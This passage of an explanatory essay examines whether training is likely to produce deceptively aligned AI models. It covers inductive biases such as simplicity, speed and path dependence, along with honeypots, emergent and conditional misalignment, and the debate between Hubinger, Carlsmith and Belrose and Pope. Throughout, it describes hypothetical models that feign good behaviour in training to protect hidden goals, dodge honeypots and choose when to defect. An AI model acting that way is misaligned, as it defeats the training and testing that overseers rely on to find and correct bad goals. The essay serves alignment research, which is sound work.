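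Hubinger guesses that the model would usually become more cautious, because raising its level of "paranoia" would be a much smaller change than replacing all the machinery it already has for deception. He argues for this but doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

Developers could keep raising the model's threshold with more convincing honeypots. If the threshold rose above any level of confidence the model reached in deployment, its motive would no longer affect what it did. But this requires honeypots at least as convincing as the real opportunities, and evaluation awareness makes those hard to build.

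The CoinRun results are somewhat encouraging because a few new inputs changed what the agent pursued, even in places where no training coin had been. But those agents learned from the mixed levels during ordinary training, not during retraining after someone had caught them misbehaving. They also had no reason to hide anything, since they went right because that had worked. The results are evidence that new inputs can correct a mistaken goal, but we can infer little from them about a goal that survives because the model conceals it.

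Developers could also discard a model that fails and train another. Suppose they train 100 models, 50 of which are deceptive, and a honeypot catches 40 of the deceptive models and none of the aligned ones. Discarding the 40 leaves 60 models, of which 10, or about 17%, are deceptive. If developers instead retrain the 40 and this removes the motive to deceive every time, 10 of the 100 models are deceptive. If retraining only makes the 40 more cautious, 50 of the 100 are still deceptive and all 100 now pass.

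With these numbers, retraining must remove the motive in more than five sixths of the models it is used on to leave a smaller share of deceptive models than discarding does. The developers can't check this by running the honeypot again, because every retrained model passes.

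## What settles the choice when scores tie

When several models tie, training still ends with one of them. Researchers call whatever makes training favour one model over another that fits the data equally well "inductive bias". Reizinger and colleagues compare it to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some of the tied models more often than others. They attribute to it their ordinary models' tendency to match the numbers of a's and b's after impossible prompts.

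### Gradient descent on the shape-and-colour model

In the shape-and-colour example, we can work out exactly which model training picks. Since every training object's colour value is three times its shape value, each update changes w₂ three times as much as w₁. A model that starts with both weights at zero therefore moves along the direction (1, 3), whichever objects it sees and in whatever order. With w₂ = 3w₁, the condition for zero loss becomes

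w₁ + 9w₁ = 1,

so training ends at (0.1, 0.3), which is the mixed model.

Colour supplies nine tenths of this model's output because its values are three times as large as those for shape. This makes w₂ grow three times as large as w₁, and the model then multiplies w₂ by the larger value. If the developer measured colour in units three times as big, every training object would have equal shape and colour values, and the same procedure would end at (0.5, 0.5). The output on the reversed object would then be 0 instead of −0.8. Changing the units therefore changes what the model does on new objects, even though it adds no information about the target.

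The starting weights matter too. Training moves the weights only along the direction (1, 3), so it ends at the zero-loss model closest to where it started.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Share of training output from colour | Output on the reversed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.2) | 60% | −0.2 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | (1, 0) | 0% | 1 |

All three final models have zero loss. A developer who wanted the shape-only model could get it by starting at (0.9, −0.3), but would have to know in advance that shape was the right feature.

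### Simplicity bias

Large networks are too complicated for this kind of calculation, so researchers look for general tendencies. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find algorithms that take few bits to specify in the weights. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes an algorithm's simplicity in terms of the length of the code needed to write it down.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a number below a million is prime. It could try dividing the number by every integer from 2 up to its square root, which takes only a few lines of code. Or it could store a list of all 78,498 primes below a million and look the number up. Both algorithms give the same answers, but the list takes far more bits to specify.

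Random weights are more likely to implement the shorter of two algorithms. Each bit an algorithm needs roughly halves the share of weight settings that implement it, so an algorithm that needs 10 bits takes up about one setting in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits takes up about one in a million. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an early case that this is why neural networks do well on new data. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function it computes, and many settings give the same function. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites evidence that a function's share of the settings falls roughly exponentially as its complexity grows. It also cites work in which changing how the random networks were set up weakened this bias and made the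 networks generalise worse, so its strength varies between networks.

No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result, so experiments have to measure simplicity in other ways. One measure is the share of inputs for which a small change to the input would alter the function's answer. A function with few such inputs counts as simple.

Different measures of simplicity can also disagree, so the claim that training favours simple models is not a prediction until someone specifies the measure. In the shape-and-colour example, the shape-only and colour-only models each have one non-zero weight, while the mixed model, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, has two. The mixed model is therefore the least simple by number of non-zero weights. But it is the simplest by the sum of squared weights, which is 0.1 for the mixed model, about 0.11 for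 colour only and 1 for shape only.

### Speed bias

Speed bias is a preference for algorithms that need little computation for each input. It can conflict with a preference for simplicity. For example, looking up a prime in a stored list is fast but requires a long list, while trial division is short to write down but can take up to about a thousand divisions.

In an ordinary network, speed mostly acts as a limit, because an algorithm that needs more steps than the network has layers doesn't fit. Models that write out their reasoning can take more steps on harder inputs by writing more. Hubinger suggests that this may create a preference for whichever algorithm takes the fewest steps on each input, so that a model uses one algorithm for easy inputs and another for hard ones.

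Hubinger doubts that a strong speed bias would survive in competitive AI development, because developers build bigger networks so that they can do more computation. His main evidence is double descent. In the example he shows, researchers trained translation models of different sizes. As the models got larger, their loss on new text rose until they were just big enough to fit the training data, then fell again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore give about the worst loss of any size tested. He concludes that real-world data favours simple algorithms over fast ones.

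This experiment doesn't cleanly separate speed from simplicity, because the size of a network limits both the computation it can do and the length of the algorithm it can store. Hubinger predicts that double descent should disappear if researchers could make models available to training in order of simplicity instead of size, and testing this would help separate the two. He also says that he is fairly confident about the biases toward simplicity and speed, and that there are certainly others.

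### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if the final model depends on what happened during training, such as which feature the network learned first. Simplicity and speed are properties of the finished algorithm, so if training is strongly path-dependent, we also need to know how gradient descent could reach that algorithm. To judge this, Hubinger asks how many changes a route requires and how much each one improves the score, since gradient descent follows the steepest improvement available.

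In the slightly larger network from earlier, with weights a and b for shape and c and d for colour, an early lead can decide the outcome. Each weight's update is proportional to the weight it is paired with, so larger weights grow faster. Suppose a and b start equal, c and d start equal, and the steps are very small. Because colour values are three times as large as shape values, the colour weights grow by the cube of the factor by which the shape weights grow. If the shape weights double, the colour weights grow to eight times their starting size.

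If all four weights start at 0.01, colour supplies about 99.8% of the final output. But if the shape weights a and b start at 0.1 and the colour weights c and d at 0.0001, the shape weights are large enough to fit the data before the colour weights catch up, and shape supplies about 97%. On the reversed object, the first network returns about −1 and the second about 0.94. Both networks returned almost zero for every training object before training and fit the data perfectly afterwards.

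There is good evidence of path dependence in real networks. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the hundred copies of BERT on the same examples, but the copies differed widely when word order mattered. Hubinger also points to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn a task well in one run and almost nothing in another with the same setup.

Other evidence suggests that the course of training matters little. In "grokking", for example, a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then reaches an exact solution. If it reaches that solution every time, its early mistakes don't affect the final result.

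One network can show both strong and weak path dependence, since the copies of BERT differed widely in only one category of the stress test. Hubinger treats the two as ends of a range. In his 2022 talk, he leaned slightly towards weak path dependence but thought both were very plausible.

### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

We can test whether path dependence is weak by comparing gradient descent with random sampling. Suppose we draw a network's weights at random, keep the network if it fits all the training data, and otherwise discard it and draw again. This procedure follows no path. If gradient descent produces each function about as often as this procedure does, its path can't matter much.

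In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network a million times to separate even digits from odd ones, using the same 10,000 images and stopping each run when the network made no training errors. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 new images, and they treated each different set of labels as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets.

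Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. Gradient descent and this random sampling had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of gradient descent's results and 99.96% of the random sampler's. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the results from both methods, and each one's probability usually differed by no more than a factor of ten between the methods. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling.

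Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training, in the way weights map to functions, and that the training method and its settings make a smaller difference. They got similar results with other network designs, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

This experiment, however, provides less evidence than it appears to about models that tie across the whole training distribution. The 100 new images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks counted as the same function if they labelled those images identically, even if they would have disagreed about every reversed object or its equivalent. Gradient descent and random sampling could therefore match on this test and still tend to produce different models among those that tie.

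Later work also found larger differences. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew real networks at random instead of using an approximation. This is feasible only with very little data, since random guesses would label 16 images correctly only about once in 65,536 attempts. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks that fitted all 16 classified 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent.

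An earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues had found almost no difference. Peleg and Hein traced this to the starting weights, which were so large that the loss and the updates became tiny as soon as the network labelled every training image correctly, so training effectively stopped early. With those starting weights, gradient descent scored only 83.6%. Peleg and Hein also used gradient descent to further train networks found by random sampling, which already labelled every training image correctly. Almost all of them improved on new images. Gradient descent could still lower their loss by making them more confident in the right labels.

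Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite, but still far too large to check one by one. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination adds to a penalty that makes returning to it less likely. Once the algorithm visits all the combinations equally often, a larger penalty means a more common combination.

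The table shows their results for the smallest of three network designs, which had about 76,000 weights and had to recognise all ten digits.

| Training images | Accuracy with random weights | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was always smaller with 600 images than with 30, though it didn't shrink at every step. In a deeper network, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. If the gap keeps shrinking overall with more data, that would fit the close match Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images. But 600 images is very little data, and Pakman and colleagues warn that their networks differ from ordinary ones.

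The network's width and depth also seem to matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified stand-in for a full neural network. It proves that random sampling fails to generalise when the network is wide compared with its depth, so gradient descent is necessary there. When the network is deep compared with its width, random sampling is enough. Peleg and Hein's experiments partly support this, since widening their networks improved the results with gradient descent but not with random sampling.

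These results suggest that random sampling is a reasonable first approximation to training when data is plentiful, but does not fully explain it. All the experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model.

### Volume and the free-energy formula

To the extent that training resembles random sampling, it is more likely to find whichever of two equally scoring solutions occupies more volume in weight space. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the "volume hypothesis" as the idea that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

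Researchers can test this by training one network on a dataset and another on the same dataset plus extra examples with wrong labels. Both fit the original data, but the second does badly on new inputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) concludes that volume can explain why ordinary training never ends with a network like the second one, but adds that gradient descent also has other biases.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for how volume settles a tie. Imagine dividing weight space into regions, each surrounding a different solution. The evidence for a region is the total probability that its weights give to the training data, with each weight setting counted according to its prior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives the result that a Bayesian sampler ends up in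 a region with a probability proportional to its evidence. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its evidence, so the sampler favours the region with the lowest free energy. With plenty of data,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the best weights in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ (lambda) measures how quickly the region shrinks as we require a loss closer to L. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of L is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

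With n examples, weights whose average loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n make the data so improbable that these weights add almost nothing to its total probability. The remaining weights have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each gives the data a probability of about e^(−nL). Multiplying this volume by this probability and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula, nL + λ log n.

If two regions have the same L, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy. Suppose a model has a single weight and two solutions, both with zero loss. Around the first, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the best weight. Around the second, it grows as the fourth power, so the loss is flatter there. To keep the loss below ε, the weight must stay within √ε of the first solution or within the fourth root of ε of the second, so λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

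With 10,000 examples, ε is 0.0001, and these distances are 0.01 and 0.1. The sampler is therefore about ten times as likely to end up near the second solution as near the first. With 100 million examples, it is about a hundred times as likely.

This is consistent with the earlier result that more data cannot change the odds between tied models. That result applies to the two exact solutions, which predict the data equally well. But each has neighbours that fit slightly less well, and more data rules these out. It does so faster around the first solution because its valley is steeper.

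If the losses differ, nL eventually matters more than λ log n, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose one solution's average loss is 0.0001 higher but its λ is 10 lower. The sampler is more likely to pick that solution up to about 1.4 million examples, and the lower-loss solution after that. If the losses are exactly equal, λ continues to affect the choice however much data there is.

The learning coefficient, λ, is closely related to simplicity. In a model whose d weights all need exact values, λ is d/2, so each weight adds half the logarithm of n to the free energy. With a million examples, that is about 10 bits per weight. A solution that leaves many of its weights free to vary has a smaller λ and takes fewer bits to specify.

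The formula does not settle every tie. In the two-weight shape-and-colour model, the solutions form a straight valley with the same cross-section throughout, so λ is 1/2 for all of them. The solution the sampler finds then depends on the prior, whose effect is in the smaller terms the formula omits.

The formula also describes an ideal Bayesian sampler, and training may not behave like one. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* explains that gradient descent would sample this way if each step included the right amount of random noise and training ran long enough. Actual training stops after a limited time, so it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. If a network's final state depends strongly on the path training takes, the formula could identify the best region without predicting where training ends.

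### The same behaviour in a different context

Developers can also influence how a tie is settled by changing the context in which training rewards a behaviour. Some of the clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

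Betley and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. These models still learned to write insecure code, but they showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests. The code fits a malicious assistant with or without this request, but with the request it also fits an assistant that is trying to help with a lesson.

Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. When developers expect some of the training data to reward bad behaviour, they add an instruction that permits it, such as saying that exploiting flaws in the tests is allowed. They later use the model without the instruction. They hope the model learns "do this when the instructions permit it" instead of "do this whenever possible". Both rules produce the same outputs in training because the instruction is always present.

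Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) say in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. They tested the method by fine-tuning models on three kinds of bad data: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. In all three cases, it prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts. But the models still misbehaved when the inoculation prompt was present, in ways that went beyond their training data. Innocent prompts with a similar form could also trigger this misbehavior, even if they had the opposite meaning.

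The models therefore seem to have learned a broader condition than the developers intended. "Misbehave when the prompt gives permission" and "misbehave when the prompt resembles one that gives permission" fit the training data equally well.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the resulting models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. In one version of the test, they also told the models to format the answer as a Python string.

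| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations penalised a model that was malicious everywhere, but not one that was malicious only when the context looked like code.

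Another experiment used recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish or seafood. When these made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. A model that poisoned fish recipes and was otherwise harmless would have fitted the training data just as well.

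The order of training can also affect how a model behaves. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. This is a form of path dependence, since the earlier stage still affected what the models did even though the last stage taught only good behaviour.

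Inoculation prompting left less hidden misalignment when the model trained on answers it had generated itself. When the answers came from elsewhere, adding written reasoning to them also reduced the misalignment. Neither change removed it completely. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods can be worth using, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and make it less frequent on the prompts that trigger it.

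## Which motive would the tie-breakers favour?

Simplicity, speed and path could settle a tie between motives just as they settle one between shape and colour, but researchers disagree about which motive would win. Hubinger guesses in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training would by default produce a deceptively aligned model, whether or not training is path-dependent. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own training and is somewhat more capable than people. These estimates depend on how much weight each author gives to a handful of arguments, not on measurements.

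### Counting the goals

Hubinger first counts the ways each kind of model could get a perfect score in training. An internally aligned model has essentially one, because it must have the intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a few more, because different pointers can lead to that goal. A deceptively aligned model can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, stamps or gold coins, because any of these would give it a reason to behave well until training ends. Since deceptive models with a perfect score far outnumber aligned ones, training seems likely to produce a deceptive one.

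*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A lot depends on that condition. Carlsmith points out that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

Carlsmith separates two versions of the argument. The strict version assumes that training is equally likely to pick any model with a perfect score. He hesitates to accept this because classes of models may differ in ways that affect which one training picks. Similarly, even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't say where Bob ate without knowing which food he likes. In the version that persuades him, which he calls "hazy" and admits is informal, many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so we should give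 scheming substantial probability until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope reject both versions because the same reasoning would prove something false. Their example is a network that learns to add two whole numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, but the training data contain only 992 problems. A function that gets those right can give any answer to the rest. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions are useless at addition. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, no network would learn to add, but networks trained on these problems do generalise to new ones.

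Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training finds better ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on held-back data. The resulting networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

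Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide the rolls of a die by which face is up, each face gets one sixth, but if we divide them by the exact angles at which the die comes to rest, the principle implies that it will usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner.

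Several commenters on the post accept that training doesn't choose evenly among functions, but argue that we should count settings of the weights instead. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. A program for addition takes up 200 of them and leaves 800 free, so 2⁸⁰⁰ settings implement it. A table of the training answers takes up 700 and leaves 300 free, so 2³⁰⁰ settings implement it. Even if each of those 2³⁰⁰ settings gave a different wrong function, addition would still have 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings as all the wrong functions combined. When it counts settings, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise.

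Counting also stops being a separate argument once we weight everything by simplicity. In another comment, someone asks what counting then adds, and the answer seems to be very little. One of the defenders agrees that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a short specification leaves more bits free. The comparison then depends on how many bits each motive needs.

The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. We know that networks seldom overfit badly because we can test them on held-back examples, which an overfitted network fails but a deceptively aligned model would pass. So although the success of deep learning on new data is strong evidence against the indifference principle, it gives us hardly any evidence about which of two models we would get if both generalise in testing.

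### A comparison in bits

Hubinger compares the motives by treating a model as a combination of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and assuming that only the goal differs between the three classes. Here is what the weights might have to specify, with invented numbers.

| Class | What the weights specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal, written out in full | 300 |
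| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to what the developers want | 120 |
| Deceptively aligned | A simple long-term goal | 40 |

The deceptive model needs 80 fewer bits than the corrigible one. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, the deceptive model is 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as likely. Its advantage grows if the developers want something more complicated, because the aligned models then need more bits and the deceptive model still needs 40. But if the intended goal is very simple, the advantage can vanish. For this reason, Hubinger is less worried about models that only learn to predict text, since "predict the next word" might be as short as any long-term goal.

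The deceptive model's lead also depends on it needing nothing else. If carrying out the deception takes another 80 bits of machinery, the two models are level. If it takes 100 bits, the deceptive model needs 140 in all, and the pointer is ahead by 20 bits, or about a million to one.

The most obvious extra machinery a deceptive model might need is a pointer to what its developers want. Like a corrigible model, it has to find this out, in its case to imitate an aligned model. If the pointer takes the same 120 bits as the corrigible model's, the deceptive model's total is 160 bits, and it loses by 40.

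An audience member put a version of this to Hubinger, who replied that the deceptive model needs more computation but not more weights. Its weights don't have to specify what the developers want. It works out from its own goal that it should do whatever training rewards, then looks up what that is in its world model. The result exists only in the activations. The corrigible model needs a stored pointer to what the developers want, because finding that out isn't a means to any other goal it has.

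Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning may require additional weights. The model has to work out when playing along serves its goals and when to stop, which may be harder to add if its goals and abilities are hard to separate. Hubinger's reply works best for a model with a general planner that can handle any goal equally well, because deception is one more problem for that planner to solve. A model that relies on narrower habits would have to learn this reasoning separately.

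### How much does a pointer cost?

Carlsmith also questions the figure of 120. Every capable model already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward, so all the classes need the same machinery to represent them. The classes differ in the machinery needed to make one concept rather than another the goal. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic idea of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once you have both concepts, it isn't clear that pursuing one takes more machinery than pursuing the other.

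Pointing at a more complex goal would take more bits if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered list, with simple ones first. Writing the position 15 takes 4 bits and writing 125,355 takes 17, so pointing at the later entry would take 13 more. Carlsmith uses this kind of picture to put an upper limit on the difference. Suppose that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Each can have its own 50-bit label, so if the intended goal is about as easy to point at as the average concept, a schemer saves at most about 50 bits.

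Whether the 50-bit ceiling is large depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple algorithms leave more weights free for improving the score. At one weight per bit, 50 bits would free only 50 weights out of a trillion, which is negligible. If training instead resembles random sampling, 50 bits would multiply the simpler algorithm's odds by about 10¹⁵. Experiments comparing gradient descent with random sampling used networks too small to settle which explanation fits a large language model.

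Another reason Carlsmith distrusts the simplicity argument is that it predicts strange goals. If training strongly favours the simplest long-term goal and the path it takes doesn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because hydrogen is easy to specify. In most accounts of deception, the model instead keeps a goal related to the one it was learning. One could reply that things prominent in training become simpler to specify, but that would make the intended goal simpler too.

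The pretending model behaves well to protect its goal from modification. If training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway, good behaviour doesn't protect it, and a model that understood this would have less reason to pretend.

### How many bits underwater?

Hubinger describes alignment as "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favours the deceptive model by that many bits and developers have to supply at least as many to offset them. Ten bits correspond to odds of about a thousand to one, and he suggests that combining several models might be enough at this level. Developers who could train several thousand models and recognise an aligned one would probably find one among them, but they would need about 10²⁴ models to overcome the 80 bits in the example. They would have to change which model training favours instead, and more examples of good behaviour wouldn't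 do that, because every model in Hubinger's comparison already behaves perfectly.

Carlsmith is more hopeful that training can overcome a large number of schemers. In his made-up example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would make up the difference, which isn't many in a large training run. But a step can only favour non-schemers if schemers score worse, so the calculation depends on the claim that scheming makes a model perform somewhat worse.

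### A short step with a large gain

If training is strongly path-dependent, the length of a goal's description matters less than how training reaches that goal. In every route Hubinger considers, the model has first learned a proxy, a goal that roughly matches the intended one in training. For example, its goal might be whatever its rather unreliable gold-coin detector picks out. Training then has to make the model's behaviour match what the developers want.

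Training produces an internally aligned model only if it perfects the proxy before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy that already works fairly well brings a smaller gain than the last, while learning about the world brings large gains early. The model will probably understand what the developers want well before its own goal matches it. He calls this gap an "overhang", because the model isn't using knowledge that could raise its score.

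A corrigibly aligned model closes the gap by replacing its proxy with a pointer, but many pointers are slightly wrong. The model might follow whatever a particular computer records, whatever the person in a certain chair wants, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Training has to correct each of these mistakes, and the gains from doing so shrink here too.

The deceptive route keeps the proxy goal but removes its time limit. For example, a model whose goal was to get gold coins in the next episode now has the goal of getting them indefinitely. It can then infer that it should do what training rewards, so its score immediately rises to the highest level its understanding allows.

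Carlsmith thinks that because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them is more likely to lie near the model's current goal. But he also sees a serious difficulty, because gradient descent moves in small steps and can't jump to a distant, better model. Suppose that training has a month left and the model cares only about the next hour. If training extends this to two hours, the model still gains nothing from protecting its goal until the month is over. Its score doesn't improve, so gradient descent doesn't favour extending the goal further. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that a gradual route exists, given how many weights the model has.

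The pointer is easier for training to reach in this respect. Hubinger describes how a new circuit that reads the developers' wishes from the world model could start with a small influence on the model's actions and gain more as it performed better than the old proxy. A long-term goal could take over in the same way if some trace of one were already there, but we would then have to explain where that trace came from.

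Carlsmith adds that gradient descent could close the overhang in other ways. It could give the model the goal of getting reward on the current task, which would raise the score at least as much as making it a schemer. Training has also rewarded the intended goal from the beginning, so the model's proxy goal may already be closer to that goal than to any that would motivate scheming.

### What does the model learn first?

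The deceptive route requires a model to acquire a lasting goal of its own before training has pointed it at the intended one. The model must also have situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training and how that training works. For language models, the order could easily be different. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and in doing so they learn what people mean by honesty or by following instructions. Developers train them to act on such concepts only afterwards. If a model has no long-term goal at that point, the easiest way to improve it may be to aim it at a concept it already has.

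The model's concept of its developers' goal doesn't need to be accurate. Suppose a model tries to follow its developers' ethical rules but misunderstands some of them. It has no separate goal to hide, because its own goal is the same as its concept of theirs. When the misunderstanding lowers its score, training improves both. If a model's goal is instead to make paperclips, training can improve its concept of the developers' goal without changing its own.

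Long-term goals and situational awareness may also be slow to appear because each depends on the other to produce deception. A model must both care about more than the present task and know something about its training before deception can follow. Adding a little of either one alone therefore doesn't increase reward through deception.

Both sides agree that a model comes to understand the world early in training. Hubinger argues that this creates the overhang that a deceptive model exploits. The opposing view is that the right target is therefore available before the model has any reason to deceive.

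Carlsmith accepts that the period before situational awareness is valuable, because a model that doesn't know about training will take power when it is offered and be corrected. He is less sure how long the period lasts. A model trained on text already knows a lot about machine learning and may need to learn little more to recognise its own situation. Developers may not know when that happens, or may not think of every bad goal to test for beforehand. Models could also develop long-term goals for reasons other than the rewards of deception. Companies want models that can carry out long projects, and even harmlessness can involve concern for the distant future, as when a model refuses to help build a bomb that won't go off for decades.

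### Does extra reasoning cost more than a simple goal saves?

All parties agree that deception takes extra computation. Carlsmith thinks that noticing the advantages of good behaviour may be fairly easy for a schemer, but that knowing when to stop behaving well is much harder. He compares this to choosing when to launch a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep staging false opportunities. A schemer that also sabotages its developers' work while it waits has more to hide and risks a lower score.

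He tries a rough calculation in which a network can do 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input, and a schemer uses 10 of them deciding to play along. That is 0.1% of the computation it could have used on the task. He also supposes that a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights, or 0.0001% of the network, and this is the most that a simpler goal could save. As a percentage, the extra computation is a thousand times the saving in weights.

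The percentages are of different quantities, however, and nobody knows how many fewer weights would offset one extra step of computation. Carlsmith also notes that a network could do some of the scheming in parallel with its task, or remember its decision instead of remaking it each time. Still, he concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simple goal. This is one of his main reasons for hope.

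Hubinger replies that a developer who favoured speed strongly enough to prevent deception would end up with an uncompetitive product. Rewarding short reasoning on each input would help only in part, because the model might skip deception on easy inputs and still use it on hard ones. This is a good objection to a plan that needs a strong preference for speed, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's position. If scheming already uses far more resources than it saves, a mild preference may be enough.

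Carlsmith's "not-your-passion" argument describes another possible disadvantage of ulterior motives. He imagines two people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, one because they love it and the other for money to spend on paperclips. Even if they are equally intelligent, we might expect the first to be better at it, because that person's tastes and habits all concern bricks. A model that cares directly about its task could have the same advantage over one that does it for some other reason. The comparison may not carry over to models, though, because people have competing needs and get bored.

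Belrose and Pope go further and argue that the known biases of networks point against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Both points are now weaker evidence about current models. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long chain over many passes through the network, and Santos-Grueiro's small Llama model learned to switch its behaviour on a cue when training rewarded the switch. That result doesn't show whether training would produce such a switch without rewarding it.

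### Is there a goal to swap?

The bit comparison treats the goal as a separate part that training could replace without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope think this is the deeper mistake. In their view, a network learns many habits triggered by different situations, and its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. A part that could accept any goal would be inefficient, because the model would have to keep information it doesn't need for its actual task.

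They add that even an explicit goal inside a system need not make it scheme. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With more and more plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever instead of operating. It would have no particular tendency to choose blackmail or hacking, although a successful threat might well prevent lawsuits.

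This example shows that searching for a high score is different from scheming, but a more capable planner that understood the classifier and its own position in the hospital might not be as harmless. Human motives are presumably a tangle of habits too, yet Carlsmith opens with politicians and job candidates who misrepresent theirs to get ahead.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but in its natural surroundings a frog that snapped at small black dots would eat just as well, so natural selection can't have chosen between the two aims. They answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that selection only has to produce animals that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That may be right about frogs, but it helps a developer only if training includes the kinds of situations that matter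 in deployment. The shape-only and colour-only models have no meaningful inner aims, and they still give opposite answers to the reversed object.

### What recent experiments bear on

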